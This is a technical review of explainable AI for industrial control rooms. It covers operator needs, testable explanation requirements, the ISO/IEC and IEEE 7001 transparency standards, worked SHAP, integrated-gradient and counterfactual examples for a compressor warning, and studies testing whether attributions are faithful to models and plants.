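If the compressor has to be off by 06:00 and rerouting the gas takes four hours, the operator has to decide by 02:00. A warning at 20:00 leaves six hours, enough to phone the maintenance engineer and discuss the trends, while the same warning at 01:50 leaves ten minutes. One screen can serve both situations only if it shows the most urgent information first and makes the rest optional. Viebahn and colleagues take this further for power grids by analysing how operators' requirements change between timeframes and designing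 a separate way for operators and software to work together in each.

People may also differ in how accurate an explanation they need. Sheh and Monteath argue that a plausible account they will accept may serve people puzzled by a service robot better than the true one, while an investigator needs the real reason. A plausible but false account may be harmless when a robot takes a long route around a building, but an operator who trusted one about the compressor could send a technician to the wrong bearing. The operator's explanation can leave out most of what the investigator needs, but everything in it should be true.

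### What operators told researchers

The most detailed interviews come from a coal-fired power plant in Boxberg, Germany. For *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard that flags unusual behaviour in the plant and explains each warning in several ways. In September 2023, they presented it to operators on a training day, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked there for 40 years. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

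All five gave the top rating to a chart showing how much each sensor contributed to an anomaly. This is an attribution, the same type of explanation that left the compressor's operator with no next step. It was useful at Boxberg because the control room has field operators, and the chart shows where to send them. The operators also valued a comparison between a sensor's actual trend and its normal one, which they currently have to piece together from the control system's settings. Similar past cases helped most when the logbook recorded what had fixed them. Everyone agreed that the AI should only raise an alert and never intervene by itself.

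Dix and colleagues call the comparison of trends a counterfactual explanation, although they acknowledge that it differs from the usual kind. It shows the model's reconstruction of normal behaviour, not the smallest change that would have cleared the warning. The study's main weakness is that five people gave their opinions to the team that built the tool. Their ratings show what operators like, but not whether the tool would help them diagnose a fault sooner.

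Boxberg was one of eight use cases in the EXPLAIN Project, which ran from 2022 to 2025 and combined field studies and interviews with repeated tests of prototypes. The project's methods chapter lists the main interview questions, including whether existing systems are always correct and whether operators trust them, but not how many people answered. In a mine's flotation process, which separates minerals from ore, operators found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of prediction models. Some had difficulty with the uncertainty bands on forecasts. The project also found that operators think in terms of causes, while standard attributions often reflect correlations.

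Two findings complicate the division of explanation needs by role. A control-room operator at a pulp mill may have more time to study an explanation than one on a power grid, because a change in the digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips, can take several hours to show its effect. The guidebook lists who labelled the training images and when the model was last updated among the things electronics inspectors need to understand, so traceability can matter during an ordinary shift as well as after an accident.

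Other studies in these industries describe their methods more clearly than their sample sizes. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) collected requirements from pulp and paper operators during site visits, then used prototypes to compare counterfactual explanations with attributions. Viebahn and colleagues worked from scenarios of grid operation. Neither abstract gives the number of participants. Mussi and colleagues developed their scenarios in a joint workshop with representatives of two grid operators, two railways and an air traffic organisation, but don't state how many people attended. This evidence is good enough to suggest which questions an explanation should answer, but too thin to show what share of operators would understand the answers, so an owner has to test that on its own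 staff.

### A requirement that a system can fail

The EXPLAIN Project turned each need into a question that a user might ask, such as "Has it happened before?" or "Where is the anomaly coming from?" This is already more precise than "the system shall be explainable", because a supplier can see what is missing. To make it testable, the owner has to add who is asking, how long they have and how many of them must succeed. For the compressor, the requirement could read:

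> When the 72-hour failure estimate rises above 5%, a trained shift operator, using only the control-room screen, shall be able to state within two minutes (a) which measurement contributed most to the rise, (b) whether its sensor is working, (c) what the approved procedure requires next, and (d) the latest time by which they must decide. The owner shall test this in a simulator with 20 operators, each given one unfamiliar case. That sensor shall be faulty in five of the 20 cases. The system passes if at least 18 operators answer all four questions correctly in time.

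Two minutes is a judgement, slightly less than the two and a half minutes one Australian grid operator spent investigating a single alarm. The test includes faulty sensors so that operators can't pass part (b) by always answering "working". With five faults, that answer is correct at most 15 times, and the system fails.

Even if only 72% of all operators could answer correctly, the system would reach the pass mark by luck in about one test in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% could do so would take a test in which 29 out of 29 operators answered correctly. Many pipeline companies probably don't have that many operators. They could give each operator several cases, but one person's answers are not independent of each other, so ten operators with three cases each would provide weaker evidence than 30 operators with one case each. With only five people, as many as Dix and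 colleagues interviewed, a test that all five passed would show with the same confidence only that at least 55% of operators could answer correctly.

Asking operators whether they are satisfied takes less work, and the EXPLAIN guidebook includes a standard questionnaire with nine statements, such as "The explanation was easy to understand." The questionnaire can help designers find a confusing screen. But an operator could agree with all nine statements and still be wrong about which sensor had changed, so satisfaction shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

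The requirement also tests only the explanation. The guidebook recommends judging an explanation separately from the model's accuracy, and warns that operators often don't distinguish the two. A poor explanation could therefore make them distrust a good estimate. Other tests are needed to check whether the attribution is true to the model and whether operators who understand it make better decisions.

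The same form works for other people. A maintenance engineer might have one hour to identify which component to inspect first, and an investigator might have one day to work out from the log what the operator's screen showed at a given minute.

### What the two standards add

The ISO/IEC specification is most useful for the early steps. It covers the objectives of users, auditors, regulators, people affected by a system's decisions, and many others. It then classifies explanations by the audience's expertise, by completeness and depth, and by form, from numbers and text to interactive tools. An owner could use it to check whether the compressor's requirement overlooks someone, or to choose a better format for the screen. But it is intended as guidance, so the owner still has to set the time limit and the pass mark.

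IEEE's standard comes closer to a test. Winfield and colleagues explain that the draft grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, an assessor only decides whether a stated feature is present. For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. Level 3 adds a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 adds one that answers "what would you do if …?" The working group had not defined level 5 for users. For investigators, the levels start with a recording of the robot's surroundings, followed by a log of its inputs and actions, a log of its reasons and, at level 5, tools to visualise the log. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published version, IEEE 7001-2021, which also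 has five levels for each group.

Checking for features makes the assessment quick and repeatable, but a feature can be present without working for its users. A "why" button that displayed the vibration attribution could reach level 3 even if no operator understood it within two minutes. An assessor might object to the button because the draft requires information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder", but the levels don't score this. The draft has no separate group for maintenance engineers, although they may need the most detail. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, which could mean only that it has a manual. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading.

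The standard's main strength is that it requires the owner to choose a level for every group and justify not going higher. For the compressor, level 4 would be sensible for investigators, because a log of reasons is hard to reconstruct after an accident. The working group was divided about such records, since a system's account of its own reasons could add errors or bias. The owner should therefore store the raw sensor readings with the reasons, so that an investigator can check the reasons against the readings.

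### When an explanation is a conversation

People usually explain something by answering a question, noticing what the other person has misunderstood, and trying again, rather than by handing over a finished text. The EXPLAIN Project found that operators often have specific questions about a prediction and then need answers to follow-up questions. Viebahn and colleagues likewise want grid operators and their software to communicate in both directions and refine a decision together. A requirement with four fixed questions may seem to ignore this need for dialogue.

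The objection is right that nobody can list every question in advance. The compressor's operator might want to know whether last week's oil change could explain the vibration. But a testable requirement doesn't have to prescribe a fixed text. The compressor requirement states what the operator must know after two minutes, and a supplier could meet it with a single screen or a program that answers questions. IEEE's "why" and "what if" levels already require functions that respond to a user. The owner could also add a round in which operators ask whatever they like and an engineer marks the replies. A reply that the system has no information about the oil change would pass, but an invented answer would fail.

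Conversation also takes time, which the operator doesn't have when the warning comes at 01:50, so the first answer has to be on the screen before anyone asks. At 20:00 the operator has time for a longer exchange, and a colleague at the compressor may be the best person to talk to. As one field operator told Dix and colleagues, someone standing next to an engine can hear strange noises that nobody in the control room can.

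## How explanations of industrial models are computed

To show the compressor's operator which measurement raised the estimate from 2% to 9%, developers need a method that calculates each measurement's contribution. Broadly, they can either build a model that is interpretable in itself or train a more complex one and apply a separate method to its output, which gives a post-hoc explanation. The EXPLAIN Project concentrated on post-hoc methods. Each method describes one narrow aspect of the model, even when the charts look alike.

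### Models that a person can read

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the computer checks in order. For the compressor, a list could set the risk at 9% if vibration and bearing temperature are both high, otherwise at 5% if vibration is high, and otherwise at 2%. The explanation is the first rule that applies, since it gives the conditions that led to the output. Producing this explanation takes almost no computation. Training takes much more, because the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of sensors and thresholds, so developers usually settle for a good list instead of the best one. A decision tree arranges similar tests as branches, and each path from the first test to a final "leaf" works as one rule.

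An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $g_1$ is the curve for the first input. Reading one value from each curve shows how much each input added to the prediction. Engineers can also plot the curves and reject one in which a hotter bearing lowers the risk. However, a sum of separate curves can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. Suppose high vibration alone adds 3 percentage points to the compressor's usual 2% risk, a hot bearing alone adds 1, and abnormal seal pressure alone adds nothing. An additive model with these curves gives 6% when all three readings are abnormal. If the true risk is 9% because vibration is more dangerous on a hot bearing, the model underestimates it by a third. Developers can add a joint term for a pair of inputs, but each added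 pair makes the model harder to read.

Models can also start from physical equations and use data only to estimate the constants. When a bearing's temperature is steady, for example, the heat leaving it equals the heat from friction, which gives roughly

$$T_{\text{bearing}} = T_{\text{oil}} + R\,Q$$

where $Q$ is the friction heat in watts and $R$ describes how poorly the oil carries heat away. With oil at 50°C and $R$ = 0.02°C per watt, a normal bearing temperature of 70°C means 1,000 watts of friction. If the bearing reaches 85°C tonight, the friction has risen to 1,750 watts. This answers "which physical quantity has changed?", in units that an engineer can compare with the bearing's design. The equation can't tell more friction from worse cooling, though, since a higher $R$ would give the same temperature. One equation takes no noticeable time to solve, but a whole plant is different.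 *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes detailed models of chemical processes as too complex to generate the data that reinforcement learning needs.

### Sharing out the compressor's extra seven points

The most widely used post-hoc method, SHAP, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible joining order. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this to the inputs of a model in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP measures how much each input contributed to the difference between a given output and the model's average output.

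The method needs the model, the current readings and a set of past readings for comparison. To treat an input as unknown, it averages the model's output over values that the sensor might have shown. With V, T and P for vibration, temperature and pressure, suppose the compressor's model gives these outputs:

| Known inputs | None | V | T | P | V, T | V, P | T, P | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
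| Estimated risk | 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 6% | 3% | 9% |

Three inputs can become known in six orders. In each row below, the amounts the three inputs add sum to 7 points, but how those points are divided among the inputs depends on the order.

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, T, P | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| V, P, T | 5 − 2 = 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
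| T, V, P | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| T, P, V | 9 − 3 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| P, V, T | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| P, T, V | 9 − 3 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **2.0** | **0.5** |

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. If $F$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the share of input $i$ is

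$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

For vibration, this is $\frac{1}{3}(5-2) + \frac{1}{6}(8-3) + \frac{1}{6}(6-2) + \frac{1}{3}(9-3) = 4.5$.

An engineer who sees these shares would probably inspect the source of the vibration first, because vibration accounts for 4.5 of the 7 extra points. With temperature and pressure as they are, the model's output without the vibration reading is 3%, a drop of 6 points. The Shapley share is smaller because part of the effect of the combinations is assigned to temperature and pressure, so it should not be read as the amount by which normal vibration would lower the risk.

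Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing the output among the inputs has three reasonable properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a good argument for the formula, but it doesn't settle how to fill in the unknown readings. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses values that are plausible given the known ones. Their practical versions often treat the inputs as independent, which is easier to calculate but can pair tonight's strong vibration with the bearing temperature of an idle machine.

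The other difficulty is computing time. Three inputs have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, but 52 inputs have about 4.5 quadrillion, and a computer that evaluated a million per second would need more than 140 years. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) classes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as inputs are added. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, saves time by evaluating only a sample of the combinations and fitting a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the shares. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists versions for particular models, including TreeSHAP for decision trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks, but still calls the approach very time-consuming. The calculation is easy for a linear model with independent inputs, where the share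 of input $i$ is its weight times its difference from the average, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$.

### Following the model from normal to tonight

Neural networks allow a different calculation, because a computer can quickly find their gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the compressor's model has the form

$$f = 2 + 3x_V + x_T + 2x_Vx_T + x_Vx_P$$

where each input is 0 at its normal reading and 1 at tonight's. This formula reproduces all eight outputs in the example if an unknown input takes its normal value. At tonight's readings, the gradients are 6 for vibration, 3 for temperature and 1 for pressure. They add up to 10 points, although the risk rose by only 7.

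Gradients can also miss an input completely. If the estimated risk stopped rising above a certain vibration level, the gradient beyond it would be zero, and vibration would seem irrelevant on the night it mattered most. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the current input $x$. Their method is called integrated gradients:

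$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the compressor, the vibration gradient along this line is $3 + 2\alpha + \alpha$, which averages 4.5. The temperature gradient, $1 + 2\alpha$, averages 2, and the pressure gradient, $\alpha$, averages 0.5. These averages match the Shapley shares because the inputs in this formula interact only in pairs.

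The two methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which could describe the flow through two valves in series. If one valve opens from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, the flow rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first valve all the credit, because it is the tighter one at every point along the straight line. The Shapley method gives each valve half, because opening only one would let nothing through. Both answers are defensible, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Later methods replace the straight line with other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the shares still add up to the change in output, but inputs with identical roles may no longer get equal shares.

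Integrated gradients measure how much each input contributed to the change in a model's output from a baseline, so the results depend on the choice of baseline. For photographs, developers often use a black image. For a running compressor, normal operation is a better baseline than setting every reading to zero, since 0°C would be a strange bearing temperature. The method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, each of which covers all the inputs at once. Developers can check the result by testing whether the inputs' contributions add up to the change in output. The method needs access to the model's gradients, which a supplier may refuse to give, and it doesn't suit decision trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another.

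### What would have cleared the warning

A counterfactual explanation answers "what is the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output?" *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns this into a search for a new input $x'$ that gives a desired output $y'$ and stays close to the real input $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

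The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the computer raises its weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. The sum measures how far the readings have moved, dividing each change by $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, which describes how much that input usually varies. A 5°C change therefore counts for less on a sensor whose readings vary widely every day. Measuring distance this way also favours changes to a few inputs, which are easier to describe. The search needs the model, the readings and past data, and runs the model repeatedly from several random starting points. This is fairly quick when the model has gradients.

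Suppose the compressor's vibration has risen from its normal 2 mm/s to 5 mm/s and its bearing temperature from 70°C to 85°C. The screen shows a warning when the estimate exceeds 5%. If each rise is equally unusual for its sensor, the smallest change that clears the warning is a drop in vibration from 5 mm/s to 3 mm/s. Changing the temperature alone would not clear it, because the estimate would still be 6% at 70°C.

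The engineer can use the counterfactual to see which reading to watch after a repair and how far it has to fall. The Shapley shares don't include that number, but they do show that temperature and pressure raised tonight's estimate, which the counterfactual leaves out. Neither explanation identifies the damaged part, and a technician could clear the warning without repairing anything by loosening the vibration sensor.

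The answer also depends on the threshold. With the owner's 8% threshold for stopping the compressor, any of three changes would reverse the advice: vibration at 4.5 mm/s, a bearing at 80°C, or normal seal pressure. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several different answers for this reason, and warns that a useful answer must describe a situation that is possible as well as close to the actual one. Because the search does not account for causes, it may suggest lower vibration with the bearing still at 85°C, even if the same worn part causes both readings. In a model with hundreds of sensors, it may also find tiny changes to many of them that reverse the output but could never occur together in a plant.

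### What changes when the data are a history

The examples so far use one reading per sensor, but industrial models usually use readings taken over a period of time. Three sensors that report every minute for a day produce 4,320 inputs. Calculating a separate share for each would be slow, and the results would be useless on a screen, so explanation methods combine inputs.

*ShaTS* (2025) computes Shapley values for groups of readings in industrial time series. Grouping by time shows when the trouble began, grouping by sensor shows where it appeared, and grouping by process stage points to a section of the plant. In its experiments, the method sampled 20 combinations per group, or 200 for 10 time steps, 880 for 44 sensors and actuators, and 120 for six process stages. The exact method would use $2^n - 1$ combinations for $n$ groups, which is about 17.6 trillion for the 44 sensors and actuators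 but only 63 for the six stages. For the stages, sampling therefore takes more work than calculating the exact answer.

Developers can instead calculate a share for every reading and add up the shares for each sensor, but this can hide effects that cancel out. A sensor that added 3 points in the morning and removed 3 in the evening would get a total of zero. Time lags can also obscure the original cause. If a brief drop in oil pressure damages a bearing and the temperature rises an hour later, the temperature may get the largest share, although the engineer needs to know about the oil pressure.

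The Shapley method divides credit among correlated sensors. Suppose the compressor had two identical thermometers on the same bearing and its model used their average. Each thermometer would get 1.0 point, so bearing temperature would look half as important as before, although nothing about the machine had changed. Grouping the thermometers restores the 2.0 points, but this requires knowing which sensors belong together.

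Faults also spread through a plant, partly because its controllers respond to them. If cooling water arrives too warm, a controller opens the water valve further and may hold the reactor temperature almost steady. The valve's position is then the clearest sign of the fault, but it is the control system's response to the fault, not its cause.

### Explained faults in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers often test fault detection on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes unreacted material from the liquid product. The simulation includes 20 preset faults. Researchers know the cause of most of them, so they can compare an explanation with the actual cause, which is possible in few real plants.

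Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, used an LSTM to identify the type of fault from 41 measurements and 12 control settings. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence of measurements and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the network's decisions, averaged each input's share of the decision over the first 100 samples after each fault began, and compared the highest-ranked sensors with the part of the plant that the fault should affect.

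The clearest match was fault 11, a disturbance in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Both methods ranked the same three inputs highest: the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. The plant has no sensor for the incoming water, so these are about as close to the cause as an attribution could get. When the supply of one raw material failed, both methods also pointed to the valve that controls it.

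The results for fault 8 were less convincing. This fault is a change in the mix of raw materials in a feed that enters at the stripper. Integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling water and its valve highest, while SHAP ranked the compressor's power use and the separator's cooling water highest. None of these sensors is at the stripper or measures composition. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the sensors it ranked highest had moved further from normal. They reason that the control system absorbs a disturbance before it reaches distant equipment. However, a large deviation can also appear well downstream of its cause. The two methods also differed on faults 12, 18 and 20.

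The attributions were more useful for locating a fault than for identifying its cause. The same three reactor inputs were important for several faults that affect the reactor directly, including warm cooling water and a sticking valve, which need different repairs. The classifier's label separates these faults, so an engineer would have to read the label and the attribution together. The researchers also judged the matches themselves, without a score that somebody else could check. Their report describes fault 11 as a random variation in one place and a sudden step in another.

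In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) used causal graphs to trace how faults spread through the same simulated plant. A graph of 52 variables was too tangled to read, so they used SHAP to select ten and then ran five algorithms that infer causes from data. All five gave a central role to the cooling water for the reactor and the condenser. This agreement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because SHAP had already selected those variables and every algorithm used the same data. The graphs are also acyclic, so they cannot represent causal loops, although the plant recycles material and has controllers that react to their own effects.

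The underlying detector was not very reliable either. The best ten-variable model matched the 87.2% accuracy of the model with all 52 variables, but its published recall and balanced accuracy imply that it raised false alarms on about 47% of normal samples. An engineer who followed a clear causal graph from one of those alarms would look for a fault that didn't exist.

### Explaining a controller that learned by trial and error

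A reinforcement-learning controller chooses an action for its later effects, so a list of influential sensors explains only part of the choice. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined three types of explanation for a controller in a simulated system of four water tanks. The controller sets the voltage of two pumps every 20 seconds to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels.

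The system uses Deep SHAP to identify which readings led to an action, so the output being explained is a pump voltage rather than a risk estimate. The results showed that the first pump responded mainly to the level error in the second tank, and the second pump to the error in the first tank. This makes sense because the pumps' water is distributed among several tanks.

For "what does the controller expect to gain?", the system divides the expected future reward by goal and by time. If $r_{t,k}$ is the reward for goal $k$ after $t$ steps, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

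$$Q = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_K, \qquad Q_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{0,k} + \gamma\,r_{1,k} + \gamma^2 r_{2,k} + \dots\bigr]$$

where $Q_k$ is the part that comes from goal $k$, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ assumes that the controller makes every later decision. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At the value of 0.9 used here, a level error 200 seconds away counts about a third as much as one now. Plotting the parts separately showed that the controller first corrected the second tank and then both tanks together.

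The last question is "what if it had acted differently?" The user describes an alternative, such as a fixed voltage, more cautious behaviour or a simple on-off controller, and the system simulates the result. In one case, the level in the first tank briefly moved the wrong way after its target changed, which could alarm an operator. The simulation showed that the opposite action would have fixed this at once but worsened the same effect in the second tank and given poorer control overall. This is probably the most useful of the three explanations for an operator who is considering taking over, but it requires an accurate simulator and a separate simulation run for each alternative.

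A language model matches the user's questions to these tools and describes the results. The best version chose the right tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions. Kim and colleagues evaluated the explanations only through their own examination of examples, so it isn't known whether plant operators would understand them.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a readable model to imitate a neural controller on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing connections inside the substations, with 219 actions to choose from. They recorded the controller's choices whenever a line carried more than 85% of its limit, then trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to predict them.

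The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. The first figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the network preferred its most common action. In 100 new simulations of up to three weeks, the tree kept the grid running to the end 59 times, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and still chose somewhat randomly, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. A better-trained network might close the gap.

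The tree also relied mainly on how the substations were connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would therefore be misled, and any explanation needs a separate test of whether it is true to its model. The tree makes more sense as a replacement for the network, because engineers would then use it to explain only its own decisions. Even so, one decision can involve 18 successive tests, too many to read during an emergency. In one simulation, the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds want separate safety filters around it.

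Developers can avoid this translation by limiting what the program learns. Many chemical plants follow operation recipes written by people, and simple linear controllers carry out the steps. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* keeps the recipe's structure and lets the learning program adjust only the numbers in it. It reports that this needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handles safety and quality limits better. An operator who knows the recipe can see what changed, for instance that a heating step now ends at 82°C instead of 80°C, and ask an engineer about any change that looks wrong.

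## Whether an explanation is true to the model and to the plant

An explanation of the compressor's 9% estimate can describe the model correctly and the machine wrongly, or the other way round. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. A faithful explanation may still miss the physical cause, because the model may have relied on a symptom or on an accidental pattern in its training records. The maintenance engineer mainly wants the cause, while the safety manager needs faithfulness, because an explanation that happened to name the right fault could hide that the model reached its estimate for a bad reason.

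### Two thermometers on one bearing

Suppose the compressor again has two matching thermometers, A and B, on one bearing, and the supplier trains the model twice on the same records. Training starts from random numbers, so the two models differ. One uses only A and the other only B, but they do equally well in tests and give the same estimate tonight.

| | Model that uses A | Model that uses B |
|---|---|---|
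| Estimated risk tonight | 9% | 9% |
| Share of vibration | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Share of thermometer A | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Share of thermometer B | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Share of seal pressure | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Estimated risk if A sticks at 70°C | 6% | 9% |

SHAP describes both models correctly, although it attributes the 2 points for temperature to a different sensor in each. The bearing is equally hot in both cases, so an engineer would be wrong to conclude that the trouble is nearer to A. But which sensor a model uses does matter if A sticks at its normal 70°C. The estimate from the model that uses A then falls to 6%, below the 8% at which an owner who takes a possible death into account would stop the machine.

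Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair). If A outranks B in one model and B outranks A in another about equally good model, a faithful ranking must change between them. It can stay the same only by declaring a tie. As a remedy, they average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which they report brings reversals below 1%. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had pairs of inputs whose order was unstable.

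A computer has checked the proofs, which guards against mistakes in the reasoning but can't show that the assumptions fit a plant. The proofs assume that the correlated inputs are interchangeable, and two thermometers at opposite ends of a bearing are only roughly so. The averaged ranking also describes a typical model, but the model running in the control room may depend entirely on A.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, measured how much retraining a model changes its attributions. They trained an LSTM on NASA's simulated records of aircraft engines running to failure, to predict how many operating cycles each engine had left. They then retrained it from a different random start and compared the two sets of attributions for 40 test engines. The rank correlation between the sets, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.63 with integrated gradients and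 0.56 with occlusion, which blanks out a few readings at a time and records the change in output.

Both methods looked far steadier in an easier test, where the team added a little noise to the sensor readings but left the model unchanged. The correlation was then 0.98. A supplier's evidence that a chart stays stable under sensor noise therefore does not show that it will stay stable after the next model update. The tests used small networks and simulated engines, so the exact figures may not apply to a real compressor.

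### A correct chart of a symptom

Suppose tonight's trouble began with a clogged oil filter, and the model has no sensor on the oil supply. The bearing runs short of oil, heats up and starts to vibrate. SHAP divides the 7 extra points among vibration, temperature and seal pressure because it has no other inputs. The shares are faithful to the model and add up correctly, but they don't include the filter. A technician who replaces the bearing but not the filter may see the warning return.

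In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) call this the "symptom-as-cause" trap. They blame part of the problem on methods that treat sensors as independent and so test the model on impossible combinations of readings. Their own method replaces a reading with one taken from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved much as they do now.

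They tested it on records from a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors, a second benchmark and data from a blast furnace. They report that, with several different fault detectors, it identified the sensors behind a fault more accurately than earlier methods.

Realistic replacements can make the explanation less faithful to the model. If the records contain normal periods in which thermometer B read about 85°C, the method would replace thermometer A's reading with another of about 85°C. The output would hardly change, so A would get almost no credit, even in the model that uses only A to measure temperature. The method also can't find the clogged filter, because it chooses only among the model's sensors.

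*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the more radical criticism that a single score for each reading is the wrong form of explanation for a time series, because it leaves out how one variable's value at one moment affected another variable later. The paper proposes a graph of these influences as the standard of faithfulness, but leaves open how to build a method that meets it. For now, the criticism is mainly a reason to be cautious about existing charts.

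### Destroying the model to test the chart

A chart that explains a model's output can look sensible because of the data alone, whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, and compared the maps of important pixels before and after. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A faithful map should change considerably in both tests.

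Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights larger regions of a picture, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps for a trained network as for one with random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. A bird was still visible in the map after the team had randomised many layers, but the plus and minus signs were scrambled almost at once. The input's shape stays visible because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by each input's distance from its baseline. In a plant, a sensor far from its normal value therefore tends to get a large share of the attribution, even when the model has learned nothing.

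Gravanis and colleagues preferred SHAP for the raw-material feed fault in the simulated chemical plant partly because the readings of the sensors it ranked highest had moved furthest from normal. But the same might be true of SHAP's ranking for an untrained network, which weakens this reason for preferring it. Repeating the attribution with random weights would have shown how much the ranking depended on what the model had learned.

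Later studies have responded to these tests or repeated them, still mainly on images. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified a gradient method so that the outline of a handwritten 3 no longer appeared in the map of a network trained on random labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that use unmodified gradients do respond to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on an image model designed for interpretability, and its maps changed as they should. An explanation can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. For example, a chart that always doubled vibration's true share would pass because it would still depend on the model.

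### Deleting the readings that matter

A stricter test deletes the readings that an attribution ranks highest. If the model depends on them, its output should change a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues set the top 20% to zero, the predicted life of an engine changed by about 36 cycles if the readings were ranked by integrated gradients, 35 if by occlusion, and only 13 if by attention, the weights that a transformer network gives to different moments in a sequence. They conclude that attention weights shouldn't be used to name a faulty sensor, and that a supplier should publish the deletion results next to the chart.

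The advice is sound, but the comparison is not as clean as it looks. The study used a transformer for attention and an LSTM for the other two methods, so the difference in networks may explain part of the gap. Occlusion also has an advantage because it ranks readings by nearly the same operation that the test uses. The study doesn't report the effect of deleting a random 20%, which would show how much of the 36 cycles any deletion would cause.

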